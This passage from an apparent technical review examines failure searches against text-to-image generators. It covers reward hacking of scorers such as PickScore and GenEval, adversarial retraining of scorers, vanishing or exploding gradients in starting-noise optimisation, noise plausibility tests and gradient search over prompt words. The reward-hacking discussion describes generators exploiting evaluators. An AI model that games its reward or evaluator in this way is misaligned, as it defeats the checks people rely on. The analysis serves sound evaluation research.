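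That rule would miss many true failures, though. Ba and colleagues define a joint domination rate, the share of images that score no worse than a baseline on every scorer and better on at least one. Their training method reached 48.0% with two scorers and only 17.1% with four, although it won nearly 80% of human comparisons. These figures may not all use the same baseline, but four scorers evidently agree much less often than people's preferences would suggest.

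Ba and colleagues also point out that prompts differ in the highest reward a good image can reach. They blame hacking partly on training losses of the form $C-\sum_k w_kR_k$, which apply one target $C$ to every prompt. But $C$ is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient and can't be the cause by itself. A more likely cause is that this loss keeps falling as the score rises, even after the image is as good as it can be. For each prompt, they instead aim for the best combinations of scores among images generated in advance. A failure search could similarly compare an image's score with the usual range for its prompt, because a correct picture of a plain grey wall may score poorly on aesthetics.

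Liang and colleagues added HPS, a preference score, to GenEval. The images kept their objects and regained their backgrounds, and hacking started later and was milder. It still appeared with long enough training, so they recommend stopping early. A failure search could similarly stop once the score crosses the failure threshold, instead of pushing it as low as possible.

### Retraining the scorer against the optimiser

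*The Image as Its Own Reward* presents Adv-GRPO, which keeps correcting the scorer while the generator trains. The method starts from a set of reference images that serve as examples of good quality, eight per prompt, all from the stronger generator Qwen-Image. If the new images start to score higher than the references on average, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of hacking. It then retrains part of PickScore to tell the two groups apart by minimising

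$$-E_{x_r}[\log R(x_r)]-E_{x_g}[\log(1-R(x_g))]$$

where $x_r$ is a reference image, $x_g$ a generated one and $R$ the scorer's output. Whatever trick the generator has learned now lowers its score.

Twelve expert raters compared pairs of images from 100 prompts per setting, making 12,000 judgments in total. With PickScore as the reward, Adv-GRPO won 70.0% of comparisons with Flow-GRPO on image quality, according to the paper's abstract and results. The introduction gives the same figure for aesthetics. Some bias remained, because Adv-GRPO won 72.6% of comparisons with the untrained Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics but did worse than it on image quality.

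Adv-GRPO's largest win over Flow-GRPO with the same reward, 85.3% on aesthetics, came from the OCR task. The OCR program has no useful gradient, so Adv-GRPO does not retrain it, and the win is not evidence that retraining helps. Adv-GRPO instead combines the program's score with the CLIP similarity between the generated image and a reference.

The references may explain part of the success, because training the scorer to recognise Qwen-Image's pictures pushes the generator to imitate them. This should help an older model whether or not the scorer had been hacked. In a related test, the raters compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version of Adv-GRPO that uses DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, as the scorer. Adv-GRPO won over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality, so the gain probably doesn't come from imitation alone.

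Adapting the method to a failure search would require more human work. Adv-GRPO can label every reference as good and every generated image as bad because it only needs to train the scorer to recognise which group looks better. A failure search returns a mixture of true and false failures. If testers labelled them all as correct and retrained the evaluator, it would learn to accept the true failures too. So people would have to sort the images after each round of searching, and the next round might expose new errors.

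### Encoders that resist small changes

Many reward models rely on an image encoder such as CLIP's, so another remedy is to make the encoder robust through adversarial training, as with SAGE's DAT classifier. Adversarial training often reduces accuracy on unaltered images, because the encoder learns to ignore useful fine details.

A robust encoder can be the better choice for a search even if it makes more errors on ordinary images. Suppose that, in a random sample, an ordinary evaluator rejects 5% of correct images and a robust one rejects 12%. The ordinary one is better for scoring that sample. But if a search can raise those rates to 80% and 30%, it will return far fewer false failures with the robust one. These numbers are invented, and testers would need to measure all four rates for the evaluators they are considering.

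Robust encoders seem unlikely to prevent the hacking in the training studies. Adversarial training usually covers small changes to an image, while giant letters, missing backgrounds and unexpected people are large, visible ones. Robustness should help more when a classifier fails to recognise an ordinary-looking cat, but it may not be enough even then. With DAT but no edge classifier, most of the failures SAGE reported were false.

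### Checking with an evaluator the search did not use

None of these remedies makes the optimised score trustworthy by itself. With PickScore as the reward, Flow-GRPO and Adv-GRPO scored almost the same (22.82 and 22.78), but the raters strongly preferred Adv-GRPO's images. A safer procedure is to optimise against one evaluator, check the results with an independent one, and have people judge a random sample.

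Suppose a search returns 100 images, 30 of them true failures and 70 false. The table compares three ways of checking them. Both second evaluators reject 27 of the 30 true failures, but one also rejects 56 of the 70 false failures and the other only 7.

| Evaluator used for the check | True failures confirmed | False failures confirmed | Confirmed images that are true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
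| The one the search optimised | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| A second one with similar errors | 27 | 56 | 33% |
| A second one with unrelated errors | 27 | 7 | 79% |

Running the optimised evaluator again adds no information about whether the images are real failures, because the search returned them for having been rejected by that evaluator. A second evaluator with similar errors is almost as unhelpful, though its agreement looks like independent support.

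Wang and colleagues ran into this problem with UnifiedReward, a vision-language model that rates images from 1 to 5. As Flow-GRPO hacked GenEval, UnifiedReward's rating for style fell from 3.24 to 3.09, but its rating for match to the prompt rose from 3.30 to 3.45. The prompts didn't ask for any of the details that disappeared from the images. Wang and colleagues therefore left the prompt-match rating out of their corrected score for GenEval. This was reasonable, but they could do it only because they had seen the images and knew which rating was misleading.

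An independent evaluator can be useful even if it is less accurate than the optimised one. Liu, Yang and colleagues call PickScore their "golden" metric, although it averaged 69.5% on the four test collections, compared with 71.5% for the reward model they were checking. It was useful because the training hadn't exploited its errors. That advantage shrinks if testers also use it to choose the stopping point or the search settings, because they are then selecting results partly for its errors.

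People should judge a random sample of all the images the search returned, including those the second evaluator accepted. Otherwise, the three true failures it missed in the example would go unnoticed. If people judge 100 images and 80 are true failures, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish the 33% in the table from the 79%.

These studies trained or steered generators towards high scores, and none used its remedy in a search for failures. The closest evidence from a failure search is SAGE's 40-run test of the edge classifier. It remains untested whether retrained scorers, robust CLIP-type encoders or prompt-specific targets would reduce false failures in such a search.

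## Searching the starting noise: gradients through many denoising steps

Even with a perfect evaluator, a search over the starting noise needs a usable gradient through every denoising step. Liu and colleagues say that the gradient vanishes along the way, so they gave SAGE a shortcut around many of the steps. With the shortcut, the noise search succeeded far more often than plain gradient descent. But vanishing gradients may not explain the improvement, because other researchers found that gradients grew in similar generators.

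### One factor per denoising step

Let $z_T$ be the starting noise, $z_0$ the finished latent and $z_t$ the latent with $t$ steps to go. Each step turns $z_t$ into $z_{t-1}$. Its Jacobian, $J_t$, is a table of how fast each number in $z_{t-1}$ changes with each number in $z_t$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score $S$ with respect to the starting noise is

$$\nabla_{z_T}S=J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top\cdots J_1^\top\,\nabla_{z_0}S$$

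Backpropagation works through this product from right to left. If every Jacobian shrank the gradient to 0.8 of its length, 50 steps would multiply the length by $0.8^{50}$, or about 0.000014. If every Jacobian stretched it by a factor of 1.1, the gradient would end up about 117 times as long. A real Jacobian shrinks some directions and stretches others, so the same generator can produce both very small and very large gradients.

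The equation for a denoising step gives some idea of which is more likely. In its deterministic form, the widely used sampler DDIM adds no noise after the start, and a step and its Jacobian are

$$z_{t-1}=a_t z_t-b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t),\qquad J_t=a_t I-b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta}{\partial z_t}$$

where $a_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}/\bar\alpha_t}$ is slightly more than 1, $b_t$ is another fixed number and $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $a_t z_t$ carries the latent forward directly, so every step already contains a kind of shortcut. Multiplied over all steps, the factors $a_t$ come to $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_0/\bar\alpha_T}$, which is about 14 if $\bar\alpha_0=1$ and $\bar\alpha_T=0.005$. The gradient shrinks only if the network's term more than cancels this growth. Classifier-free guidance can stretch the gradient further, because it exaggerates the difference between two noise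 estimates and therefore also the difference between their Jacobians.

A large number of steps doesn't by itself make the gradient vanish. Suppose the training images follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$ along some direction. An accurate deterministic sampler then multiplies the noise in that direction by about $s$, whether it takes 50 steps or 100. With more steps, each step multiplies the noise by a factor closer to 1, and the product stays about the same. If $s$ is tiny, the gradient is correctly small, because noise in that direction barely affects the picture and a search has little to gain from changing it.

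The same reasoning applies to generators that need only four steps. Four factors of 0.8 would still leave 41% of the gradient, but each step of a fast generator replaces several ordinary steps, so the factor for each step may be much further from 1.

### Memory is a separate problem

Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from the network's forward pass, and a standard implementation stores all of them. Memory use therefore grows with the number of denoising steps, regardless of the gradient's size.

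In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) calculated the memory needed for AlignProp, a method that trains Stable Diffusion to raise an evaluator's score. Ordinary training with one image at a time takes about 20 GB, so backpropagation through 50 steps would take about 1 TB. They halved this by training small add-on matrices instead of the model's own weights. They then reduced it from 512 GB to 15 GB with gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate values and recomputes the others during backpropagation. The recomputation takes extra time.

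A noise search can do the same by storing only the latent at each step. In Stable Diffusion, the latent for a 512 × 512 pixel image usually has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 entries, so fifty latents take up about 3 MB in 32-bit precision. The search still needs memory to backpropagate through one step at a time.

Checkpointing does not change the gradient. Liu and colleagues instead fitted their baseline, plain projected gradient descent, onto an 80 GB graphics card by using 16-bit numbers and not computing gradients for the weights. Skipping the weight gradients is harmless, but 16-bit numbers can round a small gradient to zero.

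The smallest positive number in this format is about 0.00000006. A gradient entry of 0.001, multiplied by the factor of 0.000014 from the example above, becomes 0.000000014 and rounds to zero. It would stay nonzero in 32-bit precision, which is enough for this search because it uses only the sign of each entry. An entry of 0.000000014 moves the noise as far as an entry of 100, but an entry of zero doesn't move it. Rounding errors can also flip the sign of a small entry, and the search then takes a full-sized step in the wrong direction.

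Multiplying the score by 1,000 before backpropagation would keep this entry above the limit without changing the gradient's direction. Liu and colleagues don't mention such scaling or report gradient sizes, so we can't tell from their results whether gradients vanished in the generator or were rounded to zero because of the number format.

### SAGE's shortcut

SAGE adds a perturbation $d_z$ to a random draw of noise $z$, so the generator starts from $z_T=z+d_z$. During the search, it also mixes the perturbation into the latent at a later step:

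$$z_t^*=0.9\,z_t+0.1\,d_z$$

In the main experiments, this happens 20 steps before the end. The perturbation now affects the score along two paths. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the score with respect to $z_t^*$, and let $P=J_{t+1}J_{t+2}\cdots J_T$ be the combined Jacobian of the steps before the shortcut. Then

$$\nabla_{d_z}S=0.9\,P^\top g_t+0.1\,g_t$$

If the first term vanishes in the early steps, the direct term, $0.1\,g_t$, remains. It has to pass through only the last 20 steps, and its factor of 0.1 makes no difference because SAGE uses only the signs.

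SAGE removes the shortcut before it makes the final image, so the perturbation then acts only through the early steps. To first order, a step of size $\alpha$ along the direct term changes the score by

$$-\alpha\,g_t^\top P\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_t)$$

The score falls only if $g_t^\top P\,\mathrm{sgn}(g_t)$ is positive. Suppose the latent has two numbers and $g_t=(1,-1)$. The search lowers the first number in the starting noise and raises the second. If the early steps swap the two, the first number rises and the second falls in the latent at step $t$, so the score rises.

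The shortcut probably works better on real denoising steps. The term $a_t z_t$ passes each number on to the same position. In the bell-curve example above, every factor is positive, so the shortcut would always point downhill. It is more likely to mislead when the early steps rearrange the scene, for example if noise in one corner determines where the cat will sit.

Liu and colleagues checked that the shortcut doesn't distort the images by comparing 256,000 pairs of images, made with and without it. The classifier's top answer differed in 0.02% of pairs, and the probability of the object changed by 4.7% in relative terms. These small differences also mean that the direct path has little influence on the image. Nearly all of the perturbation's effect comes through the early steps, which the direct path bypasses, so the method works only as far as those steps keep the perturbation's direction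 roughly intact.

### What the noise searches found

The table shows the noise results for all four generators. "Non-Gaussian" is the share of successful finds that Liu and colleagues classed as outliers, unlikely to come from an ordinary random draw.

| Generator | Search | SSR(A) | SSR(H) | Non-Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Plain gradient descent | 64.3% | 12.5% | 75.0% |
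| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SAGE | 100% | 80.7% | 12.7% |
| DeepFloyd | Plain gradient descent | 59.8% | 11.3% | 72.4% |
| DeepFloyd | SAGE | 100% | 74.6% | 14.1% |
| GLIDE | SAGE | 100% | 88.9% | 8.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | SAGE | 100% | 85.0% | 7.4% |

SAGE's advantage is too large to be due to chance, but the baseline's results don't look like those of a search with no gradient. The perturbation starts at zero and would stay there if every entry of the gradient were zero, so the search would succeed only when the original random draw already gave a bad image. The baseline's automatic success rate of 64.3% means the noise moved and the classifiers' score fell. Most of those successes were false failures, so the baseline seems to have been better at misleading the classifiers than at removing the object.

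Liu and colleagues also moved the shortcut to different steps and ran 100 searches for each position. The last column assumes that every success people confirmed was also an automatic success.

| Steps from the end | SSR(A) | SSR(H) | Automatic successes that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71% | 71% |
| 5 | 100% | 69% | 69% |
| 10 | 100% | 74% | 74% |
| 20 | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| 30 | 100% | 75% | 75% |
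| 40 | 86% | 78% | 91% |

They attribute the fall in SSR(A) at step 40 to vanishing gradients. The fall is much too large to be due to chance, but SSR(H) was highest at that step. The differences in SSR(H) are small enough to be due to chance, so sending the gradient through 40 steps did not measurably reduce the number of true failures. It may have reduced the number of false ones.

A likely reason is that late steps mainly affect style. Liu and colleagues found that gradients from the last few steps tended to change an image's style but not the object's outline, and their classifiers had trouble with unusual styles. Prabhudesai and colleagues saw a similar division when they switched off AlignProp's trained matrices for part of the sampling. The early steps contributed mostly to content and the late steps to fine detail.

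Human-confirmed success was 78% when the gradient crossed 40 steps, but 12.5% when it crossed the whole chain without a shortcut. Gradual shrinking of the gradient is unlikely to explain such a sudden drop. The 16-bit format might explain it, because a gradient abruptly becomes zero once it is too small for the format to represent. Another possibility is that the exact gradient is better at finding the small changes that fool a classifier, whereas the shortcut's rougher direction causes larger changes to the scene.

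Running plain gradient descent in 32-bit precision with checkpointing would test the first explanation. StyleGAN-XL offers another test because it makes an image in a single pass, with no denoising steps. If plain gradient descent also did badly on it, a long denoising chain couldn't be the main cause, but Liu and colleagues don't report that experiment.

### Gradients that grow

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by backpropagating through all 50 denoising steps, a method they call DRaFT. The gradient exploded as it covered more steps. Clipping the gradient's norm to a very small value substantially improved training through all 50 steps but made almost no difference when the gradient covered only the last step.

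*You Only Look One Step* (2025) reports the same pattern for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Gradients from ordinary backpropagation grew sharply with the number of steps, while those from a shortcut method, SDO, stayed stable. That experiment stored the original weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that can represent far smaller numbers than the one Liu and colleagues used.

These studies measured gradients with respect to the weights, not the starting noise. Every step uses the same weights, so their gradient is a sum of one contribution from each step and can grow just because there are more steps. But Clark and colleagues also found that a gradient through more than 30 steps was nearly at right angles to the gradient through the last step alone. If gradients had shrunk as they passed back through the steps, the contributions from early steps would have been too small to change the direction so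 much.

The closest evidence on starting noise comes from *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance* (Wallace, Gokul et al., 2023). Its method, DOODL, changes the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to lower a chosen loss. In one experiment, DOODL worked best with the gradient multiplied by 0.1, whereas a method that computed gradients through only one denoising step needed a multiplier of 30. Wallace and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients that grow through repeated passes of the network and to momentum, which carries over part of each earlier update. Their momentum setting can enlarge an update by up to ten times, so momentum alone doesn't obviously explain a 300-fold difference. However, the ratio is only a rough guide because the two methods apply the gradient in different ways.

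None of this rules out vanishing gradients in Stable Diffusion 2.1, DeepFloyd or GLIDE. Measuring the gradient's length after each step, in 32-bit precision, would show whether they occur.

### Cutting the chain short

Clark and colleagues address this by backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps, a method they call DRaFT-K. When they trained Stable Diffusion to score higher on the preference model HPSv2, the average score rose from 0.270 to 0.303 with backpropagation through all 50 steps, to 0.343 with the last ten and to 0.350 with the last five. Small values of $K$ also save time and memory.

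AlignProp cuts off backpropagation after a random number of denoising steps, between 0 and 50, in each update. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that full backpropagation led to a form of reward hacking in which the model collapsed within two passes through the training data and drew the same image for every prompt. A fixed cut-off avoids this collapse but favours short-term effects, and varying the cut-off reduces that bias.

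Neither form of truncation works directly for starting noise. DRaFT-K can ignore the early steps because all steps share the same weights, so a weight update computed from the last step also changes the others. The starting noise enters only once, at the beginning. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) expresses DRaFT-K as giving no guidance to steps before the cut, so the truncated gradient for the starting noise is exactly zero. SAGE gets around this by copying the gradient from the cut to the beginning, but the copied gradient may have the wrong direction.

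Another option is to use a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step. A search could then keep the starting noise fixed and change only the noise added in the last ten steps, which would give a correct gradient through a short chain of steps. But by then the sampler has largely settled the content of the picture, so this search would probably find more flaws in detail than missing objects.

### Exact gradients through the whole chain

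DOODL avoids the memory problem with a sampler that can run backwards. Its sampler, EDICT, keeps two copies of the latent, $x$ and $y$, and updates each with the help of the other. In simplified form, one step is

$$x'=a\,x+b\,\Theta(y),\qquad y'=a\,y+b\,\Theta(x')$$

where $\Theta$ is the denoising network and $a$ and $b$ are fixed for the step. Given $x'$ and $y'$, the program can recover the earlier values:

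$$y=\frac{y'-b\,\Theta(x')}{a},\qquad x=\frac{x'-b\,\Theta(y)}{a}$$

Backpropagation can therefore reconstruct each state as needed, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of steps. EDICT also averages the copies reversibly to keep them close together.

Wallace and colleagues came close to a failure search in one experiment, where they used DOODL to lower the aesthetic score of photographs as well as to raise it. They also mention that DOODL is more likely than one-step guidance to warp the contents of a picture. This could be an advantage in a search for distorted images, but a tester would have to repeat every failure found this way with the normal sampler, because EDICT follows a slightly different route from noise to image. A starting array that fails with EDICT may work well for users.

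Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, use checkpointing with a normal sampler. Their method, DNO, can change the noise added at each step as well as the starting noise. With 50 steps and 16,384 entries per array, that makes about 836,000 numbers. They prove that an ordinary gradient step of size $\ell$ improves the expected reward $r$ by at least

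$$\Big(\ell-\frac{\ell^2L}{2}\Big)\,E\,\|\nabla_z r\|^2$$

where $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. A search for low scores can use $-S$ as the reward. The formula shows the harm that both gradient problems do. If the gradient vanishes, so does the guaranteed improvement. If small changes in the noise have huge effects, $L$ is large, and the guarantee holds only for steps smaller than $2/L$.

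DNO can also work with an evaluator that has no usable gradient. It estimates how the score changes with the image, then backpropagates exactly from the image to the noise. A tester could therefore use a closed vision-language model as the judge, but would still need the generator's weights.

Exact gradients are slow to compute. Clark and colleagues ran their own version of DOODL with checkpointing and 20 updates per image, and it took about 60 times as long as ordinary sampling. At that rate, a search that used all 500 updates SAGE allows would take about as long as generating 1,500 images.

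A one-step generator has no chain of denoising steps, so the gradient passes through the network once and can't vanish or explode across steps. ReNO, a noise-optimisation method from 2024, was designed for such models. However, a failure found in a one-step model may not occur in the slower model it imitates.

### Searching without gradients

The simplest alternative is to draw noise at random and keep the images with the lowest scores. A sample of 1,500 images will almost certainly include a failure that occurs in 2.7% of draws. The chance falls to 78% for a failure rate of 0.1% and to 14% for a rate of 0.01%. Gradient search is therefore most useful for rare failures. Liu and colleagues compared their noise search with plain gradient descent but not with random draws, so it isn't clear how many of SAGE's successes random draws would also have found.

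*MIRA* (Zhai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) made this kind of comparison for high scores. On 45 prompts about animals, it compared a noise optimiser with a random search that kept the best of 50 images, giving both the same amount of time. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the optimiser's image in 53% of cases when the goal was beauty, which can't be distinguished from chance with so few prompts. The optimiser won 80% of comparisons when the goal was a very dark image and 82% when it was a very bright one. Such images are rare among random draws, so guidance should help find them.

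Other gradient-free methods use the images generated so far to choose which noise to try next. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Evolutionary Algorithms* (2025) searches the noise with an evolutionary algorithm, which creates variations of good candidates and keeps the best. A program can also estimate a gradient by moving the noise slightly in random directions and recording the change in score. Because the noise has 16,384 numbers, the cosine similarity between one random direction and the true gradient is typically about 1/128. Reaching a similarity of 0.5 takes about 4,096 independent directions, each with its own image.

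These methods don't require access to the model's weights, but most require control over the noise. If a service accepts just a prompt, a tester can only request new images.

| Method | What it changes | Memory | Gradient | Problem reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | Starting noise | Grows with the steps after the shortcut | Approximate | Vanishing gradients |
| DRaFT | Weights | Reduced by checkpointing | Exact | Exploding gradients |
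| DRaFT-K | Weights | Low for small $K$ | Ignores early steps | Worse results for large $K$ |
| AlignProp | Weights | 15 GB with checkpointing | Random cut-off | Collapse with the full chain |
| DOODL | Starting noise | Constant | Exact for its own sampler | Growing gradients |
| DNO | Noise at any step | Reduced by checkpointing | Exact | Implausible noise |
| ReNO | Starting noise | One step | No long chain | Reward hacking |
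| Evolutionary search | Noise | No backpropagation | None | |

### Noise that passes a test for randomness

A noise search can also find a failure by using starting noise that users would never get. The Shapiro–Wilk test for normality flagged 12.7% of SAGE's noise arrays as outliers, compared with 75.0% for plain gradient descent and the roughly 5% expected by chance. If people's verdicts are independent of the outlier test, about 70% of SAGE's searches found a true failure with acceptable noise, compared with 3.1% for the baseline.

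Part of this difference may come from how far each search moved. An array also counts as an outlier if its variance exceeds 1.05, while a genuine array has a variance of about 1. A perturbation unrelated to the original array pushes the variance past this limit once it changes entries by about 0.22 on average. SAGE's average step is 0.025, so nine steps in the same direction are enough. A search that needs more steps to succeed is likely to produce more outliers, even if its failures are equally real.

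The Shapiro–Wilk test also ignores the order of the numbers. Sorting an ordinary noise array so that the smallest values are at the top of the picture and the largest at the bottom doesn't change the test result, mean or variance. But the generator then starts from a smooth ramp that random sampling would practically never produce. A search can create subtler patterns by pushing neighbouring entries in the same direction.

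Testing the correlation between adjacent entries would catch many of these patterns. In genuine noise this correlation is close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.01 for 16,384 entries, while in the sorted array it is almost 1. Testing at several distances would be better, since a pattern may repeat over wider gaps.

### Failures that almost never happen

SAGE's noise search found two kinds of failure. Some images were distorted, while others looked natural but showed only a typical background without the object. To find the second kind, Liu and colleagues used a classifier that recognises distorted images to steer the search away from them.

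They also examined the space around the noise arrays that led to distorted images. Starting from one array, they gradually widened the allowed range of each number until the noise became an outlier or the image no longer failed. They report that any array within these ranges gave a similar distorted image, even with other prompts. They conclude that the failures form connected regions and can occur with "meaningful probability" in random sampling.

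A connected region does have a probability above zero, but it can be absurdly small. The chance that one standard Gaussian number lies between −0.1 and 0.1 is about 8%. The chance that 16,384 independent numbers all do is

$$0.0797^{16{,}384}\approx 10^{-18{,}000}$$

A box of the same size anywhere else is even less likely to contain a random draw, because the Gaussian density is highest at zero. For a box around zero to contain 1% of random draws, it would have to span about −3.6 to 3.6 for each number, which includes nearly every value the number takes.

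Failures that users encounter must therefore have a different shape. They may depend on only a few combinations of the numbers. For example, if an image fails whenever the noise lies more than 1.93 units from the centre in one particular direction, 2.7% of random draws will fail, although the failure region includes almost any value of any single number.

The same picture shows why even a perfect test for normality can't measure how common a failure is. If a failure region begins 6 units out in one direction, about one in a billion draws will land in it. A search can reach it from a typical draw by changing each of the 16,384 numbers by about 0.05, or two average SAGE steps if the signs are right. This raises the variance by about 0.002, far below the limit, so the array can still look like ordinary noise while producing an image that no user is likely to see.

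Random sampling directly measures how often failures occur. Liu and colleagues ran SAGE on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, ranked them by how quickly the search succeeded, and chose five common objects from the categories where it succeeded fastest. They then generated 5,000 random images of each object. The table compares these results with those from the search for missing objects.

| | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | GLIDE |
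|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images in random draws | 2.7% | 9.2% | 50.5% |
| Automatic search success | 32.0% | 41.5% | 96.5% |
| Relative size of the failure region | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.060 |

All three measures rank the generators in the same order, so the noise search may be a useful quick check of stability. Three generators are too few to show how closely the measures are related, though, and the search success rate can't replace the failure rate, since a 32.0% search success rate corresponds to failures in 2.7% of random images. The noise search was most convincing here as a way to choose objects, with random draws then used to measure how often they failed. Because the chosen objects are fragile, an average object would probably fail less often.

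### Keeping the noise or the image plausible

A search can also restrict the noise while it runs. After each update, DOODL rescales the array to its original length, which is usually close to 128 for 16,384 numbers. This stops the noise from becoming too strong but doesn't prevent patterns, since an array of all 1s also has a length of 128.

Tang and colleagues found that optimising the noise sometimes produced images that had high rewards but were unlike the generator's usual output. They added a penalty, based on statistics for high-dimensional Gaussian noise, that discourages improbable noise arrays. This penalty can detect correlations that the Shapiro–Wilk test misses. But it can't exclude the one-in-a-billion failure described above, because the noise array that produces that failure has no unusual statistics.

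Zhai and colleagues argue that any restriction on the noise is insufficient, since a tiny change to the noise can produce a very different image. Their method, MIRA, adds a penalty based on what happens during denoising. For each step, it takes the network's score function $s$, an estimate of the direction in which the latent becomes more probable. It then minimises

$$-r+\beta\,E\Big[\sum_t\sigma_t^2\big(\|s_t^{\text{original}}\|^2-\|s_t^{\text{new}}\|^2\big)\Big]$$

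where $r$ is the reward, $\sigma_t$ the noise level, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The two score functions come from the original and the optimised noise. Zhai and colleagues derive the sum as a manageable substitute for the KL divergence between the two distributions of images.

MIRA's images stayed closer to the generator's normal output than DNO's. Their measured distance from a set of 900 ordinary images was 0.063, compared with 0.281 for DNO. When both methods tried to make a picture as dark as possible, DNO produced an almost black image and lost the white cat from the prompt, while MIRA kept the main contents. Human raters chose MIRA over DNO in 80.3% of comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but in only 55.8% on the newer SDXL. On the one-step SDXL-Turbo, they chose MIRA over ReNO in 63.4% of comparisons. MIRA's peak memory use was 9 GB.

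The penalty compares only the total size of the scores, so it is not a true distance between images. Two very different pictures can have a penalty of zero, and the value can be negative. Zhai and colleagues leave open how closely the penalty follows the real divergence.

MIRA would also need a different reference in a failure search. It keeps the new image close to what the original noise would have produced, which is usually a correct picture. If the original noise gives a cat on a sofa, an empty sofa is a large departure, so a strong penalty could block true failures along with false ones. A better reference would be a varied set of images generated from random noise for the same prompt. The penalty could then allow an empty sofa if the generator sometimes draws one, and discourage pictures that it would almost never produce by chance.

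## Gradient search over words: from optimised vectors back to language

A search can change the starting noise by any amount, but it can only swap one word for another. A vocabulary of $V$ words allows $V^m$ prompts of length $m$. CLIP's text encoder has roughly 50,000 tokens, so there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token sequences, most of them gibberish.

The lack of small steps between words is a bigger obstacle for gradient search than the number of prompts, because a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. Tokens have index numbers, but Zheng and Fang (2026) point out in *Beyond the Prompt* that neighbouring numbers usually belong to tokens with unrelated meanings.

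Token embeddings offer a way around this, because a program can optimise a vector with gradients and then look for a word near the result. SAGE's results suggest that a search can succeed less often when it has to return to language. Liu and colleagues report that, on Stable Diffusion 2.1, people confirmed success in 87.5% of searches over embeddings and 59.8% of searches over prompts, even though the embeddings had to meet a stricter standard for success. Randomly chosen embeddings never succeeded, so the gradient helped.

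### When the nearest word is the wrong one

Suppose that $S$ is the evaluator's confidence that a cat is in the picture, and that $x$ and $y$ measure how far an embedding is from the best vector along two directions:

$$S=9x^2+0.1y^2$$

| | Position $(x, y)$ | Distance from the best vector | Score $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vector | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| "watching" | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0.81 |
| "chasing" | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.10 |

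The best vector removes the cat completely, but nearest-word projection replaces that vector with "watching", which leaves the cat in place. "Chasing" works much better, though it is more than three times as far from the vector. Projection weights $x$ and $y$ equally, although the score depends far more on $x$.

Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, address this problem with PEZ, a method that consults real tokens throughout the optimisation. It keeps a continuous vector $P$, finds the nearest token embedding $P'$, calculates the gradient at $P'$ and applies it to $P$:

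$$P'=\text{Proj}_E(P),\qquad P\leftarrow P-\gamma\,\nabla_{P'}L(P')$$

$L$ is the loss and $\gamma$ is the step size. In the example, $L=S$, $\gamma=0.1$, and the search starts at "watching". The gradient there is 5.4 in the $x$ direction, so each step moves $P$ by −0.54 in that direction. After three steps, "watching" is still the nearest word, so the fourth step is the same. It takes $P$ to $x=-1.86$, where "chasing" is nearest.

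A method that replaced $P$ with the nearest word after every step would keep returning to "watching". Wen and colleagues describe this kind of stagnation in earlier methods. PEZ can also move away from a good word after finding it, so it makes sense to keep the best prompt found. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) describes doing this over 3,000 steps.

Wen and colleagues used PEZ to find prompts that describe a given image, not to find failures. They optimised each prompt to raise the similarity between CLIP's encodings of the prompt and the image, without involving the generator. They then gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 2, which shares its text encoder with the CLIP model they used, and compared the new images with the originals using a larger CLIP model. For 100 pictures from the web collection LAION, PEZ's eight-token prompts reached an average similarity of 0.697,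 while eight continuous vectors optimised without projection reached only 0.408. Optimising freely against CLIP evidently produced vectors that worked poorly in the generator, even with a shared text encoder.

Longer prompts kept improving the score that PEZ optimised, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the best images. PEZ's prompts also mixed real words with gibberish. A failure search would need a loss based on generated images, so it would have to run the generator and backpropagate through it at each of PEZ's 3,000 steps.

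### Mixing real words

Another approach is to optimise the choice of word instead of a free vector. The program gives each possible word $i$ an adjustable weight $\alpha_i$ and feeds the generator a blend of the words' embeddings $e_i$:

$$\tilde e=\sum_i e_i\,\frac{\exp\big((\log\alpha_i+g_i)/\eta\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((\log\alpha_j+g_j)/\eta\big)}$$

This formula is called the Gumbel-Softmax. The random numbers $g_i$ make the program try different words, and the temperature $\eta$ controls how much it blends them. As $\eta$ approaches zero, one word gets almost all the weight. The weights are continuous, so the search can adjust them with gradients and then use the adjusted weights to draw real words.

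Wang, Liu and colleagues use this technique in DPO-Diff (*On Discrete Prompt Optimization for Diffusion Models*, 2024), which can either improve a prompt or search for a rewording that fails. To find a failure, it maximises the mismatch between the new image and the original prompt, while requiring the two prompts to have similar meanings.

DPO-Diff first asks GPT-4 for up to five substitutes for each word in the prompt. Each word then has at most six options, including the original, so a ten-word prompt has at most $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. The search also rejects any version whose encoding by the language model T5 has a cosine similarity below 0.9 with the original prompt's encoding.

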